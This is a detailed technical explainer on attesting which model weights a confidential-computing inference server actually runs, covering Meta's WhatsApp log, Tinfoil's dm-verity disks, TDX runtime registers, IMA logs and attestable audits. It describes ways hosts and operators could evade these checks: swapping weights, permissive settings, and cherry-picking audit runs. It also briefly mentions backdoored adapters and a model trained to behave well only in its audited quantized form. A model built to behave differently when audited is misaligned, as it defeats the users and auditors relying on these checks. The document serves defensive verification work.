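Cloudflare's signature replaces the fixed reference value used in simpler systems. A phone accepts any digest with a valid proof in the right category, so it does not need a list of every approved image. This lets Meta release new software without updating the app first, but it makes the phone dependent on the log.

Each time Cloudflare signs a digest, it adds the time and an epoch number, which goes up by one. Many other transparency logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, in which a single hash depends on every entry. If the operator changed an old entry, that hash would change too, and anyone who had kept the earlier hash could prove the change.

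Meta acknowledges that its log is not built this way. Cloudflare could show a phone one digest for epoch 500 and show a researcher another, and both signatures would be valid. To discover the deception, the two would have to compare that particular epoch. Hess and colleagues suggested linking the entries:

Lₙ₊₁ = H(Lₙ, Tₙ₊₁)

Lₙ is the log's value at epoch n, and Tₙ₊₁ is the next file to be logged. Because each value depends on the one before, two people who have the same latest value also have the same history.

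Meta replied that cheating would already require two companies to work together, and that future versions would not depend on trusting any particular outside company. More than a year later, in October 2026, the white paper still described a simple log. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Cloudflare has a contractual obligation to Meta but not to WhatsApp's users. They think users' ultimate protection is the damage Cloudflare's reputation would suffer if it were caught.

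A false entry for a model would be especially hard to notice. Researchers can request the base image that matches a logged digest and examine it, but for a model they have only the digest, so they cannot tell a legitimate entry from a suspicious one.

### Expiry, revocation and reboots

At the time of the audits, old approvals never expired. Both companies pointed out that an attacker could have kept using an outdated VM image with known flaws. Meta then set a time limit for each type of file:

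| File | Can outside researchers inspect it? | How often Meta releases it | How long approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base VM image | Yes | Weekly | Weeks; three at the time of the audit |
| Language model | No | As needed | Months |
| Revocation list | Yes | Every three hours | 24 hours |

Files that outsiders cannot inspect therefore stay valid much longer than the base image. Suppose Meta logs a model in January and replaces it in February because it is highly vulnerable to prompt injection. Unless Meta revokes the January model, a VM could keep loading it for months, and it would pass every check.

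Revocation can shorten this to about a day. A hostile host might withhold the latest revocation list and let the VM keep presenting an older one, but clients will reject any list whose signature is 24 hours old. Meta describes revocation as a remedy for accidental releases. It offers little protection against Meta, because Meta decides what goes on the list.

Regular reboots limit how long changes can last when they do not appear in the attestation evidence. If someone altered the weights in GPU memory, the altered weights would remain only until the next reboot, when the VM would have to load and check the model again. The white paper does not say how often Meta reboots the VMs, and an attacker who still had access could repeat the change after a reboot.

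### The file channel that stays open

The host sends files to a VM through two channels. One carries files that never need updating, and the VM closes it before accepting any client request. The other stays open for the life of the VM because some files, such as the revocation list, have to be updated. If VMs couldn't receive new revocation lists, every VM would become unusable within a day.

This second channel is part of a diagnostic service inside the VM. Meta's engineers also use the service to investigate faults without logging in. Before the VM copies a file into memory, either the diagnostic service or the program that will use the file checks it. The launch evidence covers the diagnostic service's code, so researchers who obtain the base image can find out what the channel accepts.

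The white paper gives the revocation list as an example of what the channel carries, but it does not list everything the channel carries. If the channel also accepted models, the host could supply a different logged model hours after startup. A client that connected afterward should receive the new model's proof, but a client already in a session would have only the evidence from when it connected, which would describe the old model.

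## Checking every disk read against an attested hash

A WhatsApp client accepts any model that Meta has logged and not withdrawn, because the launch measurement is not tied to a particular one. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open-weight models from confidential VMs, instead ties each launch measurement to one exact set of model files. Its tool, Modelwrap, puts the files on a read-only disk and computes a single hash that covers all of them. The VM starts with that hash fixed in its measured settings, and the Linux kernel uses it to check the data the inference server later reads from the disk.

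Checking every disk read against an attested hash gives strong evidence of what the server can read from that disk. Tinfoil presents this as proof of exactly which model is running, but whether it proves that much depends on the rest of the VM's configuration.

### From a model version to a launch measurement

Tinfoil's *Model weights* uses Google's Gemma 4 31B as its example. The process has six steps:

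1. **Pin a version.** The user names a repository on Hugging Face and a commit, which identifies one exact state of its files. Modelwrap downloads the files and compares them with Hugging Face's checksums.
2. **Build a disk image.** Modelwrap packs the files into EROFS, a read-only Linux file system, and arranges them the same way every time.
3. **Compute a hash tree.** A standard Linux tool hashes the image in 4 KB blocks, then hashes the hashes until only one remains. This is the root hash.
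4. **Commit to the root hash.** The operator copies the root hash into the VM's configuration file. The hash of that file goes on the kernel's command line, which the hardware evidence covers.
5. **Mount the disk.** As the VM boots, it checks the configuration file against the hash on the command line. It then opens the model disk through dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that checks read-only disks, and gives dm-verity the root hash.
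6. **Check each block.** When vLLM reads the weights, dm-verity checks every block before passing it on. If a block does not match, vLLM gets a read error and never sees the data.

The company's blog post describes the root hash itself as being on the command line. The configuration file in step 4 comes from Tinfoil's more detailed account of its architecture. Either way, there is an unbroken chain of hashes:

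launch measurement → hash of the configuration file → root hash → every block of the disk

A launch measurement cannot include data that arrives after launch. But the weights are fixed in advance, so the operator can compute their hash before launch and include that instead. If the cloud host later changes one block of the model disk, the block no longer matches its hash in the hash tree. If the host also changes the tree, the top of the tree no longer matches the root hash. A new root hash would need a new configuration file, which would change the command line and the measurement, and the client would reject the VM.

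A VM could start with the correct root hash and ignore it, so the client relies on the measurement to cover the kernel and boot programs that enforce the hash, as well as the hash itself. Even then, the evidence establishes only which data the disk can deliver. It doesn't show that the server has read the disk.

### A hash tree for 140 GB of weights

With one ordinary hash of a 140 GB disk, the kernel would have to read all 140 GB to check any part of it. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the kernel check each block separately.

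The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* describes the layout. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so a 4,096-byte block holds 128 of them. Each hash block therefore covers 128 blocks on the level below:

| Level | Calculation, rounded up | Number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 140,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 4,096 | 34,179,688 |
| Hash level 1 | 34,179,688 ÷ 128 | 267,029 |
| Hash level 2 | 267,029 ÷ 128 | 2,087 |
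| Hash level 3 | 2,087 ÷ 128 | 17 |
| Hash level 4 | 17 ÷ 128 | 1 |

The root hash is the hash of the single block at the top. The four levels contain 269,134 blocks, or about 1.10 GB, which adds 0.79% to the size of the disk. Tinfoil reports about 0.8% for every model it tested. The share hardly varies with size because the levels shrink so quickly:

1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.79%

To check one block of weights, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the entry in level 1. It then hashes that level 1 block, compares the result with level 2, and continues to the top. The first block needs five hashes. Its neighbors share the same hash blocks, which the kernel can keep in memory once it has checked them, so reading the whole disk in order takes little more than one hash per block of weights.

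dm-verity checks every read from the disk, but it does not recheck data that Linux has kept in the VM's memory. If Linux discards a block and fetches it from the disk again, dm-verity checks it again. On a disk checked this way, even the path loader from the TDX study would get the same data both times.

Two optional settings weaken this protection. With `check_at_most_once`, the kernel checks each data block only the first time it is read, so a hostile host could supply the right block once and a different one later. With `ignore_corruption`, the kernel logs a mismatch but delivers the data anyway. Neither setting fits Tinfoil's description of its system. But a service could use either and still truthfully say that it uses dm-verity, so the client also needs to know the settings.

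The disk also has a header that describes the tree. The kernel does not verify this header, so a hostile host could have written it. According to Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), the software no longer reads the header. Version 0.2.1, released in July 2026, instead takes the data size from the attested configuration and fixes the hash function and block size in its own code.

### What the root hash identifies

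Anyone can check the root hash of a public model by downloading the same commit and running Modelwrap. This works only if every run produces an identical disk image, so Modelwrap fixes the versions of its tools and numbers each version of the disk layout. Anyone checking the hash has to build the image with the layout number given in the configuration file.

The root hash covers the whole file system, including the tokenizer and the model's settings. Unlike Meta's folder digest for WhatsApp, it also covers the file names.

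The root hash also depends on how Modelwrap packaged the model. Before hashing, Modelwrap adds a value derived from the repository's name and commit. Identical weights from two repositories therefore have different root hashes, and identical weights packaged with different layouts may too. A matching root hash still shows that the files are the same.

This complicates safety certificates like Imamura's, because a client cannot compare a weight file's digest directly with a root hash. For a public model, someone can rebuild the disk and hash the weight file inside it. For a private model, the auditor would need to build the disk and put its root hash in the certificate.

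Modelwrap can also package private models and encrypt them so that Tinfoil cannot read them. Users of a private model can confirm that its files are the same as last month, but they cannot learn from the hash how the model was trained or what it does.

### Build and loading times

Tinfoil measured the cost of the system itself and published build times for three models:

| Model | Size | Time to build the disk |
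|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

The two large models took about 1.3 and 1.5 seconds per gigabyte, so a 140 GB model should take a little over three minutes. The operator does this once for each version of a model.

The checks slow the server down when it loads the model. On a fast solid-state drive, with none of the data already in memory, reading the model files took about 80% longer with dm-verity. At that rate, a 140 GB read that would otherwise take 20 seconds would take 36. Tinfoil expects a newer Linux version, 6.19, to improve these reads by roughly 35%. They would then take about 17% longer than reads without dm-verity if that means 35% less time, or about 33% longer if it means 35% more data per second.

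The penalty matters more for very large models and frequent restarts. LMSYS needed 495 seconds to load a 1 TB model, so an extra 80% would add about six and a half minutes to every start. The real increase might be smaller, because LMSYS loaded its model at only about 2 GB per second, and when storage is slow, the processor can do much of the hashing while it waits for data.

Once the weights are in GPU memory, the server no longer reads them from the disk, so dm-verity does not slow down its answers. For the same reason, dm-verity cannot detect a change to the weights after that point.

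### Signed files and weights inside the VM image

The usual way to protect a published model is to sign it. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, describes the basic claim in such a signature as a named party attesting that a particular model has a particular digest. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has standardized a model signature format that lets a recipient check that a model came from the expected publisher and that nobody has altered it since.

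Tinfoil considered signatures insufficient because a hostile hypervisor could change the disk after the server checked the signatures. That objection holds for a loader that reopens the file by its path after the check, but not for one that builds the model from the bytes it checked. A remote client also needs evidence that the check took place, so the measured files must include the checking program and the public key it accepts.

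Another option is to build the weights into the VM image, as Li and colleagues did with their small model. Tinfoil says Modelwrap achieves the same result more flexibly, because one VM image can serve many models. In the table, a VM with built-in weights is assumed to hold its whole image in memory.

| | Signature checked after download | Weights built into the VM image | Disk with an attested root hash |
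|---|---|---|---|
| When software checks the weights | Once, before loading | During boot | Whenever a block comes from the disk |
| What happens if the host changes the disk later | The server may load altered weights | Nothing, because the weights are already in memory | The read fails |
| What the operator needs for a new model | A new signature | A new VM image and a restart | A new model disk, a new configuration and a restart |
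| Whether it identifies the publisher | Yes | No | No |

An image too large for memory has to stay on disk, so each read also needs a check. Microsoft describes measured boot and dm-verity as building blocks for the operating system images of confidential VMs, and Android phones have used dm-verity for their system software since 2013. Tinfoil's contribution is to apply the same method to model weights, which are also large and seldom change.

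Operators can combine dm-verity with signatures by setting the kernel to refuse any disk whose root hash lacks a valid signature. If the measured files contain both the root hash and the publisher's key, the client learns which files the server can read and who approved them. If they contain only the key, the operator can change models without changing the launch measurement, and the client knows only that the key's holder approved whichever model is on the disk.

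### Ways to serve a different model from a verified disk

A server can have the right disk attached and still answer using different weights. It might load a model from another disk or receive new weights over the network, as vLLM can. Someone could also overwrite the weights in memory, or the server could change them after reading them.

Tinfoil's blog post opens with an example of this last kind, in which a customer cannot tell whether a provider is serving the published weights or a silently quantized version. vLLM can quantize full-precision weights as it loads them from a verified disk, so every block would pass its check and the customer would still get the quantized model. To rule this out, the client has to know which options the operator gave vLLM.

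The conclusion that the disk determines the served model therefore depends on the rest of the measured software. Tinfoil's *Example configs* includes a complete configuration for running Gemma 4 31B on vLLM, which can be compared with what the client needs:

| What the client has to rule out | What the published example does |
|---|---|
| The server loads a model from somewhere else | The start command gives the path of the verified disk |
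| The operator runs a modified server | The file identifies the server's container by its digest |
| The server quantizes the weights while loading | The start command has no option for quantization |
| Someone sends the server new weights or an adapter | Outsiders can reach only four web paths, none of them for updates |
| The server downloads weights or adapters | The container has no internet access |
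| Someone changes settings at deployment | The file does not ask for any outside variables or secrets |
| An administrator logs in and changes the model | The file does not enable remote login |

The start command includes the root hash because Tinfoil names the disk's folder after it. The configuration file's hash is on the command line, so changing any of these settings changes the measurement.

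A small program in front of the server rejects any web path that the file does not list, so vLLM's contradictory documentation of `/update_weights` does not matter for outside callers. The program also forwards requests to only one port, so outsiders cannot use vLLM's gRPC interface, which is on a different port.

If vLLM crashes, the example restarts it automatically, and vLLM reads the weights from the verified disk again. A reload after level 2 sleep would also return the original weights, because replacing the files on that disk would cause read errors.

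The container is the one thing the example leaves for the client to inspect. The documentation shows a placeholder for its digest, and each operator supplies a real one. A container can include its own default settings, plugins or even a second model, and someone who has only the digest cannot see any of these. Tinfoil's *Configuration reference* requires the configuration file to be public but allows the container to be private. If the container is private, the client would know which disk is attached but could not confirm that the server uses it as expected.

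No configuration can rule out a flaw in vLLM that could let a malicious prompt run code inside the server and alter the weights in GPU memory. The example also gives vLLM some writable memory space from which programs can run, so an intruder could put more code there. dm-verity would not detect the intruder's code or the changes to the weights.

### Settings that reopen the gap

The published example is close to what a cautious client would want, but Tinfoil permits much less strict configurations. These also pass attestation, because attestation only confirms that the VM is running the published configuration.

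By default, nobody can log in to a Tinfoil VM. Tinfoil offers a debugging mode with remote login, but its client software refuses to connect to a VM in that mode. However, according to Tinfoil's *Networking & routing*, an operator can get remote control of the entire VM without turning on debugging by setting `cvm_admin: true` for a container and opening port 22. Tinfoil explains in its security defaults that such a container runs with full privileges and a writable file system. An administrator could then replace the model in memory while the client kept receiving valid attestation reports.

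The measurement covers an environment variable's value only if the file sets it. If the file gives only the name, the value comes from a separate list that the operator sets for each VM. Tinfoil similarly delivers secrets at deployment. If the file lists `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE` without a value, two VMs with the same measurement could therefore differ in whether vLLM's development mode is on. A client can see the bare name in the file and should treat it as a warning.

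The list of permitted web paths may include wildcards. An operator who uses one to allow every path would also expose vLLM's administrative calls, and protecting them would again depend on vLLM's own settings.

**Writable disks.** Operators can attach encrypted disks that keep their data after a restart, but the measurement does not cover the contents of these disks. The encryption prevents the host from forging data but not from restoring an older copy of the disk. If the server loaded adapters from such a disk, the client could not identify them, and the host could bring back an adapter that its owner had replaced.

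The links between Hopper GPUs are unencrypted, so Tinfoil's VMs won't start with several of these GPUs unless the configuration file allows it. A client can then at least see that the operator has accepted the risk.

A client can find all five by reading the file, but software that only checks whether the measurement matches a published release will miss them all. Someone has to read each release's configuration and decide whether it still ties the server to the disk.

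### Which VM the client checks

The root hash helps a client only if the client checks the VM that holds the model. A company that deploys its own container through Tinfoil can have its users check that VM directly. In Tinfoil's shared inference service, however, Tinfoil explains that the client checks only a router, a confidential VM that verifies the model's VM on the client's behalf, as WhatsApp's orchestrator does.

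The router's measured code maps each model name to a public repository of configurations. Tinfoil cannot switch a name to another repository without releasing a new router, which clients would notice. But the router accepts the latest release from each repository. Suppose Tinfoil publishes a new configuration for Gemma on Tuesday with a different root hash. The router will accept VMs that match it, but the router's own measurement will stay the same, so a client that checks only the router will get the same result on Monday and Wednesday even though the model has changed.

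Tinfoil could not make this change in secret. The configuration is public, and its expected measurement goes into a log that Tinfoil cannot rewrite. Anyone who looked could see the new Hugging Face commit, download those weights and rebuild the disk. In the same situation, WhatsApp's users have only an unexplained digest.

A client that wants to identify the model behind a particular answer has to do more work:

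1. Verify the router and ask it for its current list of model VMs, which gives the release and expected measurement for each model.
2. Find the configuration file for that release and read the root hash.
3. Read the `Tinfoil-Enclave` header that comes with the answer, which names the VM that produced it, and find that VM in the list.

The release might change between the first step and the answer, so the client should request the list again after the answer arrives. Encryption protects the header if the client connects directly to the router. But some clients, such as those in web browsers, encrypt only the body of each message, so a server in between could change the header.

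Tinfoil is testing a feature that lets a client accept only one release, identified by its digest. If the client connects directly to a model's VM, this fixes the root hash and every other setting in the configuration. For a client of the shared service, it fixes only the router's release, and the router will still accept the next release of the model.

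## Recording later loads in runtime registers and measurement logs

Tinfoil needs a model's root hash before the VM starts, so every new model requires a new configuration and a restart. An operator who adds adapters throughout the day needs another way to get the adapters' digests into the attestation evidence, such as the runtime measurement registers in Intel TDX and Arm CCA. Software in the VM can add a hash to one of these registers at any time, and the next attestation report includes the register's new value.

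Runtime registers make a load hard to hide once software has recorded it, so the client needs to know which software records loads and which loads that software can miss. The registers don't stop anyone from loading a harmful model.

### One launch register and four runtime registers

On Intel TDX, a register called MRTD holds the launch measurement. Intel says its TDX module, the software that manages a machine's confidential VMs, computes the measurement while the hypervisor fills the VM's initial memory. The module adds each page's address to a SHA-384 hash. It also adds the page's contents in 256-byte chunks, though the hypervisor may skip this step for pages that the VM will wipe anyway. After the hypervisor finalizes the measurement, nothing more can be added to it.

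The four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start at zero. Software in the VM can change them only by extending them:

new value = SHA384(old value ‖ x)

Here x is a 48-byte value, usually the hash of a file or an event. Software cannot set a register to an arbitrary value because the register's old value is part of the input.

According to the Linux kernel documentation (2025), Linux has presented each register as a file since version 6.16. Writing to a runtime register's file extends the register, and each write must be exactly 48 bytes long. The file for MRTD is read-only.

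Neither the kernel nor the hardware checks what the 48 bytes represent. A program could extend RTMR3 with the digest of an approved model and then load a different model. The register shows only that some software in the VM submitted that value at that point in the sequence.

Boot software normally uses the first three registers. In Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, RTMR0 covers the virtual firmware, RTMR1 and RTMR2 cover the kernel and operating system, and RTMR3 holds measurements of the workload. Cohere's examples for RTMR3 include the inference software and its configuration but not the weights.

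When the VM requests a report, the TDX module puts all five registers in it and protects them with a key only the CPU can use. A separate Intel program outside the VM then checks the report and signs it so a remote client can verify it.

### Replaying a measurement log

A client cannot tell from a register's value which files the server loaded, so software also keeps a measurement log. The client replays the log by starting from zero and applying the extend rule to each entry, then compares the result with the value in the signed report. The log needs no separate protection because any change to it would make the two values differ.

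Suppose a server loads a base model with digest b and later an adapter with digest a:

R₀ = 0

R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ b)

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ a)

The report contains R₂, and the log lists b and a. A toy rule in place of SHA-384 lets readers follow the arithmetic by hand. The rule multiplies the old value by 7, adds the digest, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. If b is 12 and a is 30, the register goes from 0 to 12, then to 13, because 7 × 12 + 30 = 114 and 114 − 101 = 13.

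| Log that the client receives | Replay | Does it match 13? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, adapter | 0 → 12 → 13 | Yes |
| Base model only | 0 → 12 | No |
| Adapter only | 0 → 30 | No |
| Adapter, base model | 0 → 30 → 20 | No |
| Base model, a file with digest 5, adapter | 0 → 12 → 89 → 47 | No |

With the toy rule, an attacker could easily find a number that brings the register back to 13, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-384.

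The log can end with an extra entry even if no one has tampered with it. Linux's own logging system writes each entry to the log before extending the register, so a report signed between the two steps does not cover the latest entry. The IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* advises verifiers to replay entries until the computed value matches the signed one and to discard the rest.

An intruder with enough privileges can also extend the real register. If the intruder keeps the added value secret, no log will match the register, so clients will reject the machine. But the intruder cannot remove the record of an earlier load.

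A matching replay shows that the log is the one the software recorded. The client still has to compare each digest with its list of accepted models and adapters.

### Which software keeps the record on each platform

Arm CCA and CoVE, a design for RISC-V processors, have registers much like Intel's. In *tsm*, a proposal to Linux developers, Ortiz (2024) explains that software in the VM can extend these registers after launch, that the host cannot reach them, and that the platform's signed reports include them. Notes on Arm's boot process on Rust Digger describe a bootloader that extends one of these registers, records the event in a log, and passes the log to Linux.

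AMD SEV-SNP reports have no such register, so AMD machines usually rely on a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip in which PCs store measurements. Its registers, called PCRs, follow the same extend rule. As Imamura describes it, the virtual TPM can run inside the confidential VM at the highest privilege level, where neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can alter it.

Cohere's service on Microsoft Azure uses a virtual TPM that is part of Azure's paravisor, firmware that runs inside the VM beneath the operating system. AMD's launch measurement identifies the paravisor, and the free field in AMD's report ties the report to the virtual TPM's keys. The virtual TPM then signs the PCR values with those keys, so the client has two signatures to check.

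| Platform | Where software records later events | What must work correctly to keep the record intact |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Four runtime registers | The processor, the TDX module and Intel's signing program |
| Arm CCA | Extensible registers | The processor and the firmware that manages confidential VMs |
| AMD SEV-SNP with a virtual TPM | PCRs | The processor, AMD's firmware and the virtual TPM |

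An attacker who found a flaw in the virtual TPM could rewrite the record of everything after launch. The client can at least identify the virtual TPM's version from the launch measurement and refuse versions with known flaws.

An operator can have registers without using them to record models. Cohere lists five PCRs that its clients check on AMD machines, covering the kernel, the disk's partition table, the deployment's settings, the boot parameters and the operating system image. It does not describe any of them as a record of the weights.

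On every platform, the client also has to trust the software that makes the entries. Developers on the Linux kernel mailing list (2024) compared two ways of recording containers. A trusted program in the VM can hash each container and extend a register, or the kernel can do this itself, so that the client has to trust only the kernel. Model weights can be recorded in either way too.

### What the Linux kernel can record

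The kernel's own recording system is the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* describes how it records a file:

1. When a program opens or runs a file, the kernel looks for a matching rule in its policy.
2. If a rule tells it to measure the file, the kernel hashes the contents.
3. The kernel adds an entry to the log and extends a register, usually PCR 10.

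Each entry normally contains the file's hash and the path the program used to open it. The inference server needs no changes, and a bug in the server cannot make the kernel skip an entry.

Whether IMA records weights depends on its policy. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the default policy measures programs, files mapped into memory as executable code, and files that root, the administrator account, opens for reading. Weights are data, so the default policy covers them only if the server runs as root. In the TDX adapter study, the model ran under an unprivileged account, so the default policy would not have recorded its weight files.

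An operator can add a rule to measure the model folder. But the IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax* explains that the kernel uses the first measurement rule that matches, so an earlier "dont_measure" rule could exempt that folder. The client therefore needs evidence of the policy as well as the log. The simplest way to provide it is to put the policy in the measured boot files and prevent later changes.

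IMA also skips repeated entries by default. Suppose a server loads model A, then model B, then A again. The kernel has already recorded A's hash, so the log ends with B even though A is now running. A client that takes the last entry as the current model will be wrong. Linux has a build option that changes this behavior.

LMSYS loaded a model at about 2 GB per second. At that speed, the kernel would need 70 seconds to read and hash a 140 GB file before the server could use it. IMA can instead record a digest from fs-verity, a Linux feature that keeps a hash tree for a single read-only file. The kernel then checks each block as it reads it from the disk, so it doesn't have to read the whole file first.

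Using IMA on Intel TDX takes extra work because IMA normally expects a TPM. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* presents a modified kernel that extends a runtime register instead. Intel cautions that this code might never become part of the standard kernel, and the company plans to support IMA through a virtual TPM as well. A client therefore cannot assume that a TDX report covers the IMA log just because the VM runs Linux.

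### Entries for files that someone might be changing

IMA adds a special entry, called a violation, when a file might change while a program is using it. A February 2025 message on the Linux kernel mailing list describes two cases:

- **Open writers:** a program opens a file for reading while another program has it open for writing.
- **Time of measure, time of use:** a program opens a file for writing while another program has it open for reading.

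In both cases, the recorded hash may not match the contents the reader gets. The kernel writes a hash of all zeros in the log but extends the register with all ones. A verifier replaying the log has to replace those zeros with ones, or its result won't match the register.

A violation on a weight file is a good reason to reject the server, but it doesn't prove that the file changed. Some violations are harmless, such as the IMA documentation's example of a user searching a system log while another program is still writing to it. A client that rejected servers for any violation would reject many healthy machines, so a better policy excludes system logs and treats violations on model files as serious.

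The number of violations is not informative either. The 2025 message proposes recording only one violation of each kind per open file, so a single entry could represent many accesses.

The swap that defeated the path loader in the TDX study would not necessarily cause an IMA violation. If the loader closes the file after hashing it and the attacker replaces it before the loader reopens it, no two programs need to have it open at once. IMA should still record the new file as an ordinary entry with a different hash, if the policy covers it. The client would then find two digests for one path and know that something had changed.

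IMA does not replace dm-verity, because a hostile host could still change an ordinary disk between the kernel's read and the server's.

### Weights that never pass through a file

IMA does not record weights that go straight from the network to the GPU. The IMA events listed in the Linux kernel documentation include running a program, opening a file, and loading a kernel module or firmware, but not receiving data over a network. When vLLM receives weights from a trainer through NCCL, the server never opens a weight file, so the kernel has no file to hash. If a program first saves the weights to disk, IMA can record them when the server opens the file.

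Code in the inference server could cover more cases, because the server handles the weights however they arrive. The table compares a server designed to record every load with IMA set up with a rule for model files and its default handling of repeats.

| Change | IMA | Server that records every load |
|---|---|---|
| The server reads a new model from disk | New entry | New entry |
| A trainer sends new weights over the network | Nothing | New entry |
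| The server loads an adapter from a folder | New entry | New entry |
| The server loads the same files a second time | Nothing | New entry |
| A restarted server connects to SGLang's weight cache | Nothing | New entry, if the cache supplies a reliable digest |
| The server unloads an adapter | Nothing | New entry only if the server also records unloading |
| An intruder overwrites the weights in GPU memory | Nothing | Nothing |

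An operator would have to add such recording to vLLM or SGLang.

### Digests reported by the server

To record a load reliably, the server should hash the bytes it is about to use, extend the register with the hash, and only then start answering with the new weights. If it extended the register afterward, it could answer some prompts with a model not yet recorded in the evidence. Recording first can leave an entry for a load that later failed, which is a smaller problem.

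Fast network transfers make later loads difficult to record. NCCL moves weights from one GPU to another, so the server would have to hash them on the GPU or copy them to main memory first. LMSYS updated a trillion-parameter model in about 7 seconds, which is about 143 GB per second at one byte per parameter. The machines would together have to hash the weights at that rate to avoid slowing the update.

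The server can put the digest in a register or in the report's free field. The free field is convenient because one hash can cover the model's digest, the client's nonce and the connection's key. But the server supplies a new value for each report, so a report doesn't show which models were loaded earlier. An intruder who takes over the server on Tuesday can load a different model and keep requesting reports with Monday's digest.

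The intruder could also leave Tuesday's load out of a register, but could not erase Monday's entries. This protection matters most when the suspicious load came before the intruder controlled the recording software, for example when an adapter arrived through an ordinary API call. In Red Hat's test, loading and unloading the backdoored adapter left only a routine record of a successful request. If the server had extended a register with the adapter's digest, evidence of that digest would have remained until the VM restarted.

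Using both gives the client the most information. The register shows which models and adapters the server has recorded since launch, and the free field identifies the one the server reports as current.

AMD machines can also record later loads without a virtual TPM. Galanou and colleagues built a recording system for SEV-SNP from small monitoring programs that run in the Linux kernel. The launch evidence covers this software, which then attests to its own records. The client can trust those records only if the software stays intact, because no separate register could expose a rewritten log.

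Galanou and colleagues replace IMA mainly because several customers may share a VM. IMA has one policy for the whole system, and a client needs the complete log to replay it. On a server with 1,000 customers' adapters, each customer would receive the digest of everyone else's adapter and could see how often it changed. The replacement lets each customer choose what to record and receive evidence only about their own workload.

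### Connecting a digest to test results

Two similarly named designs link a model's digest to the results of an audit. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a protected environment for each of three stages:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the audit environment, a program makes a smaller version and signs a statement containing the digests of both.
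2. **Audit.** The model's developer supplies the weights, and the auditor supplies the tests. The environment runs the tests and signs a statement that binds the result to the digests of the model, the test code and the test data.
3. **Use.** A server obtains these statements from a public log, hashes the weights it receives, and stops if the digest does not match.

For each answer, the server signs a statement covering the model's digest, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. This digest is also taken when the model loads, but each user session gets a new environment with empty memory, so the digest is never older than the session. The server therefore has to load the model again for every session, which took up to two minutes in the prototype.

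The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated environments, which cannot use a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second at $0.12 on an ordinary GPU server. Schnabl and colleagues expect confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times.

*Attestable Audit*, a 2026 design by Imamura, is mainly for programs, where the audited source code and the finished program have different digests. A second certificate, from a protected build, connects the two. The client checks that both certificates contain the same source digest and that the program's digest matches the one on the server. This prevents a developer from combining a good audit of one program with a build of another. Weights need no build certificate if the auditor tests exactly the file that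 the server loads.

Neither design forces a developer to publish bad results. Imamura points out that a developer can run many audits and show clients only the favorable ones. If an unsafe model passes a randomized test 10% of the time, a developer who runs the test 20 times has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of getting at least one pass.

Imamura recommends that clients specify the audit settings they require. This prevents the developer from choosing easy tests, but the developer could still repeat the required test until the model passes. To prevent that, the client or auditor could choose the test's random seed, which determines its random choices, after the developer has committed to the model's digest.

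### Why quantization breaks a simple match

Quantizing a model changes its file, so the original and the quantized version have unrelated digests, even if they give nearly the same answers. Call the original M and the quantized version M_q. Comparing digests can then mislead a client in either direction:

| The auditor tested | The server | Do the digests match? | Do the results apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
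| M | Loads M and serves it unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| M | Loads M and quantizes it while loading | Yes, if the server hashes the original file | Not directly |
| M | Loads a ready-made M_q | No | Not directly |
| M_q | Loads M_q | Yes | Yes |
| M_q | Loads M | No | Not directly |

The case in the second row is the most dangerous because the client gets a match, as it would with Tinfoil's verified disk. The server's evidence must therefore include the quantization setting or a digest of the converted weights.

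For the last row, the preparation statement that Schnabl and colleagues propose supplies the missing link between M and M_q. A client can then use the audit statement to connect M_q to the result. They say that this lets a developer serve the full model while convincing others that the audit of M_q is a valid approximation. But the preparation statement shows only that an approved program made M_q from M, so the client still needs evidence that the two models behave alike.

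In their own tests, the quantized model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the higher-precision version. The two versions also differed in how much text they could process at once, which may explain part of the gap. Toxic replies were about equally common, at 2.4% and 2.6%. But the quantized model's rate ranged from 1.7% to 2.4% across three machines because it chose words partly at random, so the test could not have detected a small change in safety.

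A dishonest developer might also train a model to behave well only in its quantized form. Auditing the version that will answer clients is therefore safer, even if it costs more.

### What a complete log leaves uncertain

Even if a server records every load, a client may not be able to tell which model produced an answer. If the log lists two adapters, the server could have used either or neither, so the client still needs a signed statement with each answer.

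Unloading an adapter causes a similar problem. If the server loads an adapter on Tuesday and removes it an hour later, a client that checks the log on Wednesday will still find it there. Unless the server also records removals, the client has to assume the adapter might be active. A cautious client could reject any server with an unapproved adapter in its log, but the operator would then have to restart the VM before that client would accept the server again.

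The record can also be incomplete, because an attacker who controls the kernel can prevent IMA from recording a file and can usually interfere with the server's own recording. Entries made before the attack remain reliable, so a client may be able to see a file that helped the attacker get in. After the attack, a missing entry is only weak evidence that a file was not loaded. According to the IMA documentation, IMA also does not detect changes to memory after a program has opened a file.

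A client sees only the entries that existed when the platform produced its report. For example, Cohere's clients on Intel machines could miss a load that happens while their token is still valid.

A client can close this gap by requesting one report before sending its prompt and another after receiving the answer. If the register has the same value both times, no software extended it in between, because nobody can practically return it to an earlier value. The client must also confirm that both reports come from the same run of the VM, because a restarted VM that loaded the same files in the same order would have the same register value. It can do this by checking, for example, a key that the VM creates at startup.

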